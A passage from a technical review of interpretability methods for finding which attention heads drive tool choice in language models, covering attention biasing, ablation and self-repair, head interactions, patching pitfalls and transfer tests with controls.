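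Wrong calls are usually rare and often involve similar tools, so it is best to compare them with correct calls from the same tool lists, with the tool order balanced as described earlier.

The attention sink on the first token complicates comparing tools by the difference in attention they receive. Suppose a head splits all its attention outside the first token between two tools, always giving the needed tool three times as much as the other. If the first token receives 0.6 of the attention, the tools receive 0.30 and 0.10, a difference of 0.20. If the first token receives 0.9, the difference shrinks to 0.05, although the head's relative preference is the same. Dividing each segment's total by the share outside the first token removes this effect.

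### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights can explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested mainly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, with an attention layer on top. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

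Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights match other measures of word importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but when Jain and Wallace constructed alternative weights that highlighted "was" instead, the prediction was essentially the same. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that researchers should not use attention weights to identify the words responsible for an output.

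Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but objected to the alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights for one input doesn't create a model that would produce the new weights itself. They also argued that several explanations of the same prediction can be valid, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

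Their experiments partly supported their arguments. Some of the original tasks hardly needed attention, so they can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. On one set of news articles, forcing uniform weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They also trained whole adversarial models to make similar predictions with different attention, then gave the resulting weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its context. On film reviews, this simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. But on one of the four datasets, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

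*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. The numbers do not apply directly to a transformer with more than a thousand heads, each adding to the same residual stream. The uniform-weights test still applies, and is the same edit as the uniform-attention ablation described earlier. If applying it to one head leaves the logit difference unchanged, that head's pattern explains little.

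In *Looking Is Not Picking*, a study of tool choice, Chen (2026) replies that the objection does not apply to experiments that manipulate attention. This is right about causation, because if increasing attention to a tool makes the model choose it, attention affects the choice. But the experiments may set attention weights far outside their normal range, so they do not establish that the original weights explain the original choice.

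### Blocking and biasing attention

Both common manipulations change the scores that enter the softmax. Blocking sets the decision token's scores for one segment to minus infinity, so its attention to the segment becomes zero. Biasing adds a constant $\delta$ to those scores. If the segment originally had a share $a$, its new share in that head is

$$a'=\frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{a\,e^{\delta}+1-a}$$

The other positions share the remaining attention in their original proportions. In the L25H6 example, the needed tool's segment gets 0.06 of the attention. A bias of 2 raises this share to 0.32, a bias of 4 to 0.78 and a bias of 8 to 0.995. Large biases therefore do much more than strengthen an existing preference, since at 8 the head attends to almost nothing else. A bias of −12 is practically the same as blocking.

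To test one head, researchers can block attention to part of the prompt in that head alone, and only at the decision token. This is more specific than ablating the head. If blocking the format template in L25H6 did as much damage as removing the head, while blocking either tool segment did little, this would support the view that the head reads the template. A suitable control blocks other text that contributes a similar amount to the head's output.

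A null result is harder to interpret because earlier layers may already have copied information from the tool segment to later tokens, such as those of the request, and the head can still read it from those tokens. Blocking every path out of the segment would prevent this, but it comes close to deleting the tool from the prompt. Severe blocking can also create artefacts. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* describes a finding that a token can become an attention sink if it can't attend to any earlier position.

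### Chen's study of attention to tool segments

Chen applied both the measurement and the manipulation to tool choice. The basic quantity is the average attention to a tool segment in layer $\ell$:

$$m_\ell(S)=\frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in S}A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $Q$ is the set of positions whose attention is measured, either the last prompt token or the answer tokens. Chen then averages over layers. The attention margin is the correct tool's value minus the mean for the other tools.

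The main experiment tested two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling. Chen calculated how probable each tool's name was as the start of the call and counted the most probable name as the model's choice, instead of letting the models write freely. The models failed on 198 of the 900 trials.

At the last prompt token, the correct tool received the most attention in 80% of these failures, compared with 21% expected by chance. It received less attention than the wrongly chosen tool in only 10%. This suggests that the model usually hadn't overlooked the correct tool. Chen concludes that the problem lies in the "readout", the late stage at which the model turns its internal information into a choice.

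To test this, Chen compared several ways of repairing the failures:

| Repair | Failures recovered (%) | Successes broken (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0 |
| List the correct tool first | 18.2 | 5.1 | 78.0 |
| List the correct tool twice | 16.7 | 4.1 | 78.4 |
| Raise the logit of the correct name | 59.1 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Add 8 to attention scores for the correct segment | 90.9 | 2.7 | 95.9 |
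| Add a vector for the correct tool to the residual stream | 90.9 | 1.9 | 96.6 |
| Add 8 for the correct description only, without the name | 43.9 | 38.7 | 57.4 |

Chen reports that prompt changes recovered at most 23%, compared with 59% to 91% for the main interventions on the readout. Moving the correct tool to the front fixed about 36 failures and broke about as many successes.

The repairs differ in strength, so this contrast is less decisive than it appears. A large enough increase in the correct name's logit would necessarily fix every failure, whatever its cause. An attention bias of 8 multiplies the segment's unnormalised weight by almost 3,000, while moving a tool in the list is a mild change. The results are consistent with a fault in the readout, but an intervention that strongly favours the right answer would probably also repair failures with other causes.

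Chen's second argument is that the attention bias and the residual-stream vector repaired largely the same failures, with a Jaccard index of 0.865. But each repaired about 91% of the failures, so the expected index would be about 0.83 even if they worked independently. The overlap therefore adds little evidence. Chen notes that part of the overlap is mechanical, because both interventions point towards the correct tool.

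The scoring method also matters. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the correct tool in 92.9% of cases and failed in about 64 trials. So at least 134 of the 198 failures must come from trials in which the model names the right tool when it writes freely. In those trials, the attention matches the model's usual output, and the unusual scoring method may cause the error.

The evidence that attention affects tool choice is stronger. On an artificial benchmark with six tools per prompt, Chen varied the attention bias on the correct tool's segment of the prompt from −12 to 12 in four models. Success rose from 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing, to 97%. Biasing attention towards a wrong tool lowered the correct tool's probability to 0.02. In Qwen3-8B, varying the bias on the correct tool over the same range raised success from 17.1% to 100%. Chen applied the bias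 at every position, layer and head, so a bias of −12 effectively hides the tool, and the low success rate there is unsurprising.

The effect was concentrated in late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, a bias of 8 in the last quarter of layers raised success from 81.7% to 99.2%. The same bias in all layers raised it only to 84.2%, and biasing either of the first two quarters made the correct tool less likely. For Qwen3-8B, the last quarter would be layers 27 to 35, just after L25H6, but Chen did not run this test on that model.

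How well the margin predicts errors depends on when one measures it. When the models wrote freely, the margin over the answer tokens separated correct from wrong choices with a score of 0.893, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, the score was 0.787. A head that copies a name attends to it while the model is writing it, which could make the measurement over the answer tokens circular. Excluding the name's tokens lowered that score only to 0.877, so copying explains little of the score.

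Chen also states several limits:

- The bias helps the model name the right tool but doesn't improve the arguments.
- When the models wrote freely, a bias of 8 cut the share of correctly named tools from 92.9% to 20%. A bias of 2 repaired two thirds of the wrong names and broke 4% of the right ones.
- In scripted airline conversations with several steps, biasing attention still changed the choice. But a method that used attention to pick a tool without knowing the answer, which had raised accuracy by 11.9 points on the leaderboard tasks, lowered it by 27 points.
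- The correlational results come from single runs, and the method needs access to the model's attention weights.
- Phi-3.5 did not respond at all because its code ignored the modified attention mask. Without checking that the weights had changed, one could mistake this for evidence that attention has no effect.

### What a per-head version would need

Chen's measure averages over every head, so it cannot identify any one of them. In a model the size of Qwen3-8B, a head that gives 90% of its attention to the right tool adds less than 0.001 to the average. On the artificial benchmark, the average margin ranged from about 0.03 to 0.045, depending on the tool's position in the list. A margin of 0.03 could come from 35 heads that attend only to the right tool or from a slight preference for it in all 1,152 heads. Restricting the bias to the last quarter of layers would still leave 288 heads in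 Qwen3-8B.

A per-head version would keep each head's attention row separate, correct it for the attention sink, and measure the size of the head's output from each segment. It should use the row for the token just before the tool's name, so that copying the rest of a partly written name can't affect the result. Researchers would check on held-out prompts that a candidate head's attention follows the needed tool when the request and the tool order change.

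They would then bias only that head. A small bias, such as 1 or 2, is more informative than 8 because it keeps the attention weights closer to their normal range. Applying the same bias to every other head in turn would show whether the candidate's effect on the logit difference is unusual. It would also help to report how much each head's attention changes, since the same $\delta$ changes a share of 0.5 much more than a share of 0.001. Blocking the candidate's attention to the needed tool's segment would test the effect of removing attention instead of adding it. Passing both tests would show that the head influences tool choice through what it reads from that segment, which is a stronger result than a high average margin.

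### One head across ordinary text

Even a per-head analysis would use only tool prompts, so researchers need to examine a head on ordinary text to find out what else it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that displays a head's attention on passages from a broad dataset. The tool also breaks down an attention weight into pairs of features, and does the same for what the head writes. Features are directions in the residual stream that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

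Luger and colleagues give the example of a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier study had linked to tracking line width. On line breaks, it attends from one newline to the previous one. On other text, it links the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that it does several unrelated jobs. It attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed.

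A case closer to tool choice involves a head that an earlier study had identified as selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of the passages on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it towards the output, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, though they are not fully convinced. A head that selects tools could easily have a similarly general role. Tool calls are rare in ordinary text, so the passages on which it is most active might not include any. Researchers should therefore look at both those passages and a sample of tool prompts.

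*HeadVis* also shows why a token's text can be a poor guide to what a head reads there. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in an earlier sentence, with a weight of 0.87. Another head in an earlier layer had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. In a tool prompt, the last token of a segment might similarly hold a summary of the whole tool, and a word in the request might hold information about which tool the request needs. Attention totals by segment would then show where the head reads, but not what information it finds there.

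Luger and colleagues have so far analysed one pair of tokens at a time, so their analysis would miss behaviour that depends on several positions competing for attention. They also note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less. Both gaps matter for tool choice, because several tool segments compete for attention from a decision token that may be thousands of tokens away.

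## Why can a head that matters look useless, or a useless one look vital?

Removing or replacing one head changes the input to every later layer. If those layers compensate for the missing output, an important head can appear to do nothing. The change can also disrupt those layers, making a head appear vital even though the behaviour never depended on the information it carries.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

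The best-known case comes from the GPT-2 small circuit that completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Yet removing all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 5%.

They then repeated their search on the model with the name movers ablated and found that other heads were now doing the copying. They selected the eight with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally. Anyone who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

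Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They removed whole attention layers rather than single heads, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more towards the answer. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

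Only part of that 70% came from other attention layers taking over. Late feed-forward blocks often lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". Backup and erasure can produce the same null result, as in this invented example:

| Contribution to the call-opening marker | Backup: intact | Backup: head removed | Erasure: intact | Erasure: head removed |
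|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate head | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Later component | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In both cases, removing the head leaves the output unchanged. With backup, this null result is misleading because the head supplies the logit in the intact model. With erasure, the null result correctly shows that the head has no net effect on the output, but its high direct score is misleading. Measuring the later components' direct contributions before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases.

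### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads on ordinary text, using resampling. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the output:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}_h$ is the change in the head's direct effect on the correct token. If a head adds 0.5 to that token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

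Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. An average over prompts can therefore hide both the cases where a head is indispensable and those where it is redundant.

Some of the repair doesn't involve any other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, which gives a smaller factor $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains:

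$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Suppose the token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can shrink or enlarge a logit difference but can't change which token has the highest logit. This part of self-repair therefore doesn't affect flip rates.

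They suggest that the rest happens because several heads can often do the same job. An early head may do it and also write a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. Removing the early head would then remove the signal too, so later heads would do the job instead. Consistent with this, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose contribution shrank when they fed its own output back into its input. But they observed informally that other heads don't seem to compensate when induction heads or previous-token heads are removed. If that holds in tool-calling models, ablation may be more reliable for heads that copy a tool's name than for heads that influence the decision to call a tool.

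Evidence from newer models concerns whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. When they removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer tended to write in the removed direction instead of against it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the response may be a separate form of self-repair. GPT-2 didn't show the normal reversal, so the reversal can't explain its backup name movers.

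### Testing heads together

A simple formula measures how the effects of removing two heads combine. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the damage from removing each head alone and $D_{AB}$ the damage from removing both. The interaction is

$$I_{AB}=D_{AB}-D_A-D_B$$

Suppose removing head A lowers the call rate by 2 points, removing head B also lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 60. The interaction is 60 − 2 − 2 = 56 points. Neither head would stand out in a test of single heads, but the model needs at least one of them to make most of its calls.

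A negative interaction suggests a chain. If head B only passes on what head A writes, removing either one might lower the score by 60 points, and removing both would still lower it by 60, so the interaction would be 60 − (60 + 60) = −60.

But a positive interaction in the call rate doesn't prove that one head compensates for the other. Suppose the call-opening marker leads by 5 logits on every prompt and each head adds 3 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 2, so the model still makes the call. Removing both leaves −1, and every call disappears. The heads' effects on the logits add up, and the interaction comes from the threshold. Calculating the interaction for the logit difference as well would reveal this, because it would be zero.

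The first example can also include a third head, C. Removing C lowers performance by 12 points no matter which other heads are missing, so removing all three heads lowers it by 72.

| Measure of damage, in points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head alone | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Remove it after the other two | 58 | 58 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 12 |

Tested alone, C looks six times as important as A or B. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, reverses the ranking. It is the average extra damage from removing a head, taken over every order in which one could remove the heads in a set $N$ of size $n$:

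$$\phi_h=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{h\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[D(S\cup\{h\})-D(S)\right]$$

Removing head A lowers the score by 2 points if B is still in place and by 58 if B has already been removed. Each case occurs in half of the possible removal orders, so A's average effect is 30 points. The averages for the three heads add up to the total damage of 72 points.

Shapley values have two drawbacks here. They depend on which heads are in the set, so leaving out B would lower A's value to 2. They also give A and B equal credit even if only A is active in the intact model and B acts only when A is removed. Direct attribution on the intact model can show which of them is active. Switching off only A will still lower the call rate by just 2 points, whatever A's Shapley value is.

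Testing pairs is not always enough either. If any one of three heads can do the job, removing one might lower the score by 2 points, removing two by 4 and removing all three by 60. Every pairwise interaction is then zero, because the effect of removing two heads equals the sum of their separate effects. Testing every subset of a shortlist would reveal the overlap, and ten heads have only 1,023 non-empty subsets. On 200 prompts this takes about 205,000 forward passes, slightly fewer than removing each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads in turn. Testing every pair in that model would take about 133 million. A sensible shortlist would include the candidate and the heads whose direct contribution rises most when the candidate is removed, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers.

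For larger sets of heads, researchers have to sample subsets, and the result depends on how they sample. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two logit differences. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. A greedy search for the worst subsets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Components outside the circuit were therefore still contributing much of the logit difference after those removals.

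### Damage that the intervention causes

Ablation can also exaggerate a head's role, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, even if that average carries no information about the request. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments, so they used mean ablation instead.

Rushing and Nanda measured how removing a head changes the final normalisation factor. They removed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where it had the highest direct effect. The factor shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Pushing activations outside their normal range can therefore hide a head's effect as well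 as inflate it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

When testing whether a head affects the decision to call a tool, a useful control is to replace its output with its output from a different prompt that also leads to a call. This keeps whatever the head writes on call prompts in general. If the replacement does as much damage as zeroing the head, the damage probably doesn't come from losing a "make a call" signal.

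A head can also be necessary because it supports general processing, like the universal heads described earlier. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early attention layers had large effects on the answer, even though those layers wrote almost nothing directly towards it. An early head that reads the request's verb would fit the same pattern of high damage and a low direct score, so only comparison tasks can distinguish it from a general-processing head.

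### Patches that use an unusual path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction within a component's output, instead of the whole output, can change a model's behaviour through a path the model doesn't normally use.

The paper's simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x,0,x)$, and its output is the third unit plus twice the second. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

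Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching the third unit correctly changes the output to 5. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives hidden values of $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1), because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second. From the output alone, this direction looks as responsible for copying as the third unit.

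Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the layer 8 feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. Patching one direction, found by optimisation, removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, but patching the whole block had the opposite effect, with a score of −8%. They then discarded the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, and patching the remainder removed only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, where its score fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

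*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of the optimisation method, rejects the word "illusion". It argues that genuine representations also vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine direction can fail the test. In the three-unit network, even the third unit keeps only 20% of its effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%. If we rescale what remains of each direction to unit length, both keep their full effect, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network.

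Wu and colleagues also point out that patches in GPT-2's feed-forward layers changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is important even if the preferred name stays the same, because a few such components together could change it. Both points count against treating the direction as the model's mechanism, as does the −8% for the whole block.

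A whole-head patch avoids this problem because it inserts an output that the head produced on another prompt. The problem can return when researchers search for a single direction in a head's output. If patching one direction in L25H6's output made the model call a tool instead of writing text, but patching the whole output did not, the result would be weak evidence that L25H6 normally triggers tool calls.

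### One function spread over several heads

A function may be spread across several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. For example, head P might read both the needed tool's name and a file path, while head Q reads only the path and writes the opposite of what P writes from it. The path's contributions cancel, so together the heads pass on only the tool's name. On its own, P's attention pattern would look unfocused.

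Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic, looked for features spread across several heads in an 18-layer model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads, then a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

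Any restriction should cause some loss, and the team describes the result as moderate evidence for superposition. They also found signs that functions extend across layers. A model of the information that heads in layers 4 and 10 move needed about half as many active features when it covered both layers together as when it covered them separately. But features for induction relied mainly on the induction heads the team already knew about.

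### A few heads or many?

The GPT-2 circuit offers some evidence that abilities depend on a few heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. Those 26 are 18% of the model's 144 heads. The paper's smaller figure of 1.1% counts combinations of heads and token positions, and the feed-forward blocks were left intact. Bair and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed one head and eliminated most of a model's swearing. Rushing and Nanda add that importance varies so widely between components that partial self-repair rarely changes which ones count as important.

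The argument that a function is distributed across many heads rests on superposition, backup heads and the instability of searches. In Nam and colleagues' gating experiments, repeated fits on the same task agreed on very few heads. A smaller version of the GPT-2 circuit, without the backup heads, matched the full model's logit difference even more closely than the 26-head circuit did, so reproducing a behaviour with a small set of heads doesn't show that the set includes every head that can produce it.

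These positions are compatible if a behaviour depends on a dozen heads out of a thousand, which is a small share of the model but too many to credit to one head. They conflict when someone claims that a single head is responsible, and the burden of proof should then be on the person making the claim. One test is to remove the candidate head, repeat the whole search on the damaged model, and then remove the new top head as well. If the model still calls tools after the first removal but fails to after the second, the function belongs to at least two heads. If it fails after the first removal, and controls rule out general damage, the single-head claim becomes much more plausible.

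## Can the head's output carry the behaviour into another prompt?

If the earlier tests show that removing a head lowers the call rate more than removing almost any other head, and that no backup head takes over, we know that tool calls depend on the head's output. We don't yet know what that output represents. It might represent "this request needs a tool", one tool's name, or only "JSON comes next". To find out, researchers can insert the head's output from one prompt into a prompt with a different request and see what changes. This is activation patching again, but showing what the output represents requires different controls.

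### Four kinds of evidence

A stress test of head roles from June 2026, mentioned briefly in the first section, separates four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head and measure the damage | What the head supplies |
| Decodability | Predict the task from the head's output | Whether the model uses that information |
| Repair | Remove the head, then restore its original output on the same prompt | Whether the output would do the same in another prompt |
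| Transfer | Move the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | Whether other components carry the same information |

The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Its prompts covered five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, the order of dates, and clock times. It also included factual questions for comparison. The study measured damage as the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

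For each model and task, the study picked the five heads whose removal most damaged that task relative to the worst-affected other task. Removing these heads selectively damaged their own task in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations. The full transfer test, with matched controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations that involve a computation.

Decoding was the weakest evidence. A simple classifier identified the task from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but the outputs of randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well.

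The repair score is the share of the damage that disappears when the output returns:

$$\text{repair}=\frac{D_{\text{removed}}-D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Restoring a head's output only at some positions shows when the model needs it. For Qwen's main arithmetic head, L23H12, restoring the output at the answer positions repaired all the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2%. The model needs this head's output while it is answering, so the head is a poor candidate for carrying the requested operation out of the prompt.

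### A promising head for time arithmetic

Qwen's heads for time arithmetic looked much better. The prompts ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. Restoring the top head, L0H0, at prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% at answer positions. By these measures, L0H0 could well be storing the instruction to add or subtract.

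Suppose the source prompt asks for the time three hours after 5:00 and the target prompt asks for the time three hours before 5:00. If L0H0's output carries "add", moving it into the target prompt should push the answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. In the study, moving L0H0's output from addition prompts into matched subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability.

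The control undermined this result. A source that asked for the same computation as the target raised the same answer by 1.338 nats. That source has no new operation to pass on, so a change of operation can't explain the rise. Other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones. Moving all five heads together raised the answer by 1.328 nats, less than the control's 1.600.

The patch therefore carried broad information about the source prompt. This is less surprising because L0H0 is in the first layer and receives the tokens before any other layer has processed them.

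### What each control rules out

In the same-computation control, the source prompt differs from the target in context or wording but requests the same operation. If patching from this source has the same effect as patching from one that requests a different operation, the patch carries the general context.

In the same-answer control, the source requests a different operation but has the same answer as the target. For the example above, it could ask for the time one hour after 1:00, which is also 2:00. This control identifies patches whose effect depends on the answer, or that disturb the model. When the study moved the outputs of Mistral's top five comparison heads, the share of prompts where the model ranked the right answer first fell from 0.730 to 0.645. Same-answer sources lowered it from 0.725 to 0.600, even though they could not introduce a competing answer, so the first drop does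 not by itself show a switch to the opposite comparison.

A matched random control inserts a random vector of the same length as the real change. If the random vector works as well, the size of the change explains the effect. Inserting the target prompt's own output is also a useful test of the code, since it should change nothing.

One way to combine the controls is to subtract the largest control effect:

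$$T=\Delta_{\text{source}}-\max\left(\Delta_{\text{same computation}},\,\Delta_{\text{same answer}},\,\Delta_{\text{random}}\right)$$

For L0H0, $T$ is at most 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129, whatever the other two controls show.

The study's main comparison included eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions. All eight failed to transfer cleanly. Several did almost nothing:

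| Model and task | Head | Repair from prompt positions | Change in the source's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparing numbers | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Llama, properties of digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, order of dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

One possible reason the output fully restores the behaviour in its own prompt but does nothing in another is that the head writes almost the same thing on both prompts, so moving its output changes very little. The study selected its heads by zero ablation, which also gives high scores to heads with constant outputs, as in the earlier example of head E. Comparing the head's outputs on the source and target prompts would test this explanation.

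### Function vectors as a positive control

Failed transfers are informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when there is one. The best-known examples are the function vectors described earlier. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the vector for a task $t$, such as giving the opposite of a word, is

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{A}}\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is head $h$'s average output on prompts that demonstrate the task, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of heads with the largest average patching effects on prompts with shuffled example answers. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, $\mathcal{A}$ contains 10 of 448 heads. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model gave these accuracies, averaged over six tasks:

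| Model | Prompt | Without the vector (%) | With the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The test used only questions that the model could already answer after ten correct examples, so the vector triggers an existing ability. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "The word 'x' means", the vector for opposites raised GPT-J's rate of producing an opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

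But function vectors have clear limits. With no examples in the prompt, the past-tense vector reached only 19.7% accuracy in GPT-J. Adding and subtracting vectors to build a new task sometimes worked. It reached 60% for naming the capital of the last country in a list, compared with 32% from ten examples, but only 6% for translating the last word into French. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far in using function vectors to trigger tasks without examples in Gemma 3 models. Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, so each mixes the task with its format.

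Changing only the prompt's wording seems to matter less. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took vectors from one prompt template and applied them in another, for 12 tasks in six models. For the tasks that worked best in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. But success depended heavily on the model. When the task was to name a word's category, accuracy on the original template was 8.5% in that Llama model and 90.2% in the base version of Gemma 2 9B. These results are weak evidence about what one head could do, because the vectors are differences between average residual streams, not sums of head outputs, and the accuracies are the best over many layers and strengths.

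Nadaf's results also suggest that the four kinds of evidence don't follow a strict order, since a head could fail a simple decoding test and still pass a transfer test. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model even though applying the unembedding to intermediate layers could not recover the right answer. A small neural network trained as a decoder recovered it in five of those ten.

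A transfer can also fail because no later heads read the signal, even if the signal is present. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used a function vector to make Gemma 2 2B continue an ABA pattern without examples. The vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. With nine heads that read out the rule removed, the vector achieved only 13%. This vector combined the outputs of 29 heads and was scaled up 25 times, a far stronger intervention than moving one head's output at its normal size.

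### What a failed transfer leaves open

The stress test used a function vector to check its method. On Qwen prompts that left the task open, the vector raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. The method can therefore detect a state that fills in missing information, but this check did not show that it can detect one that has to override an instruction. The failed head transfers involved this harder case.

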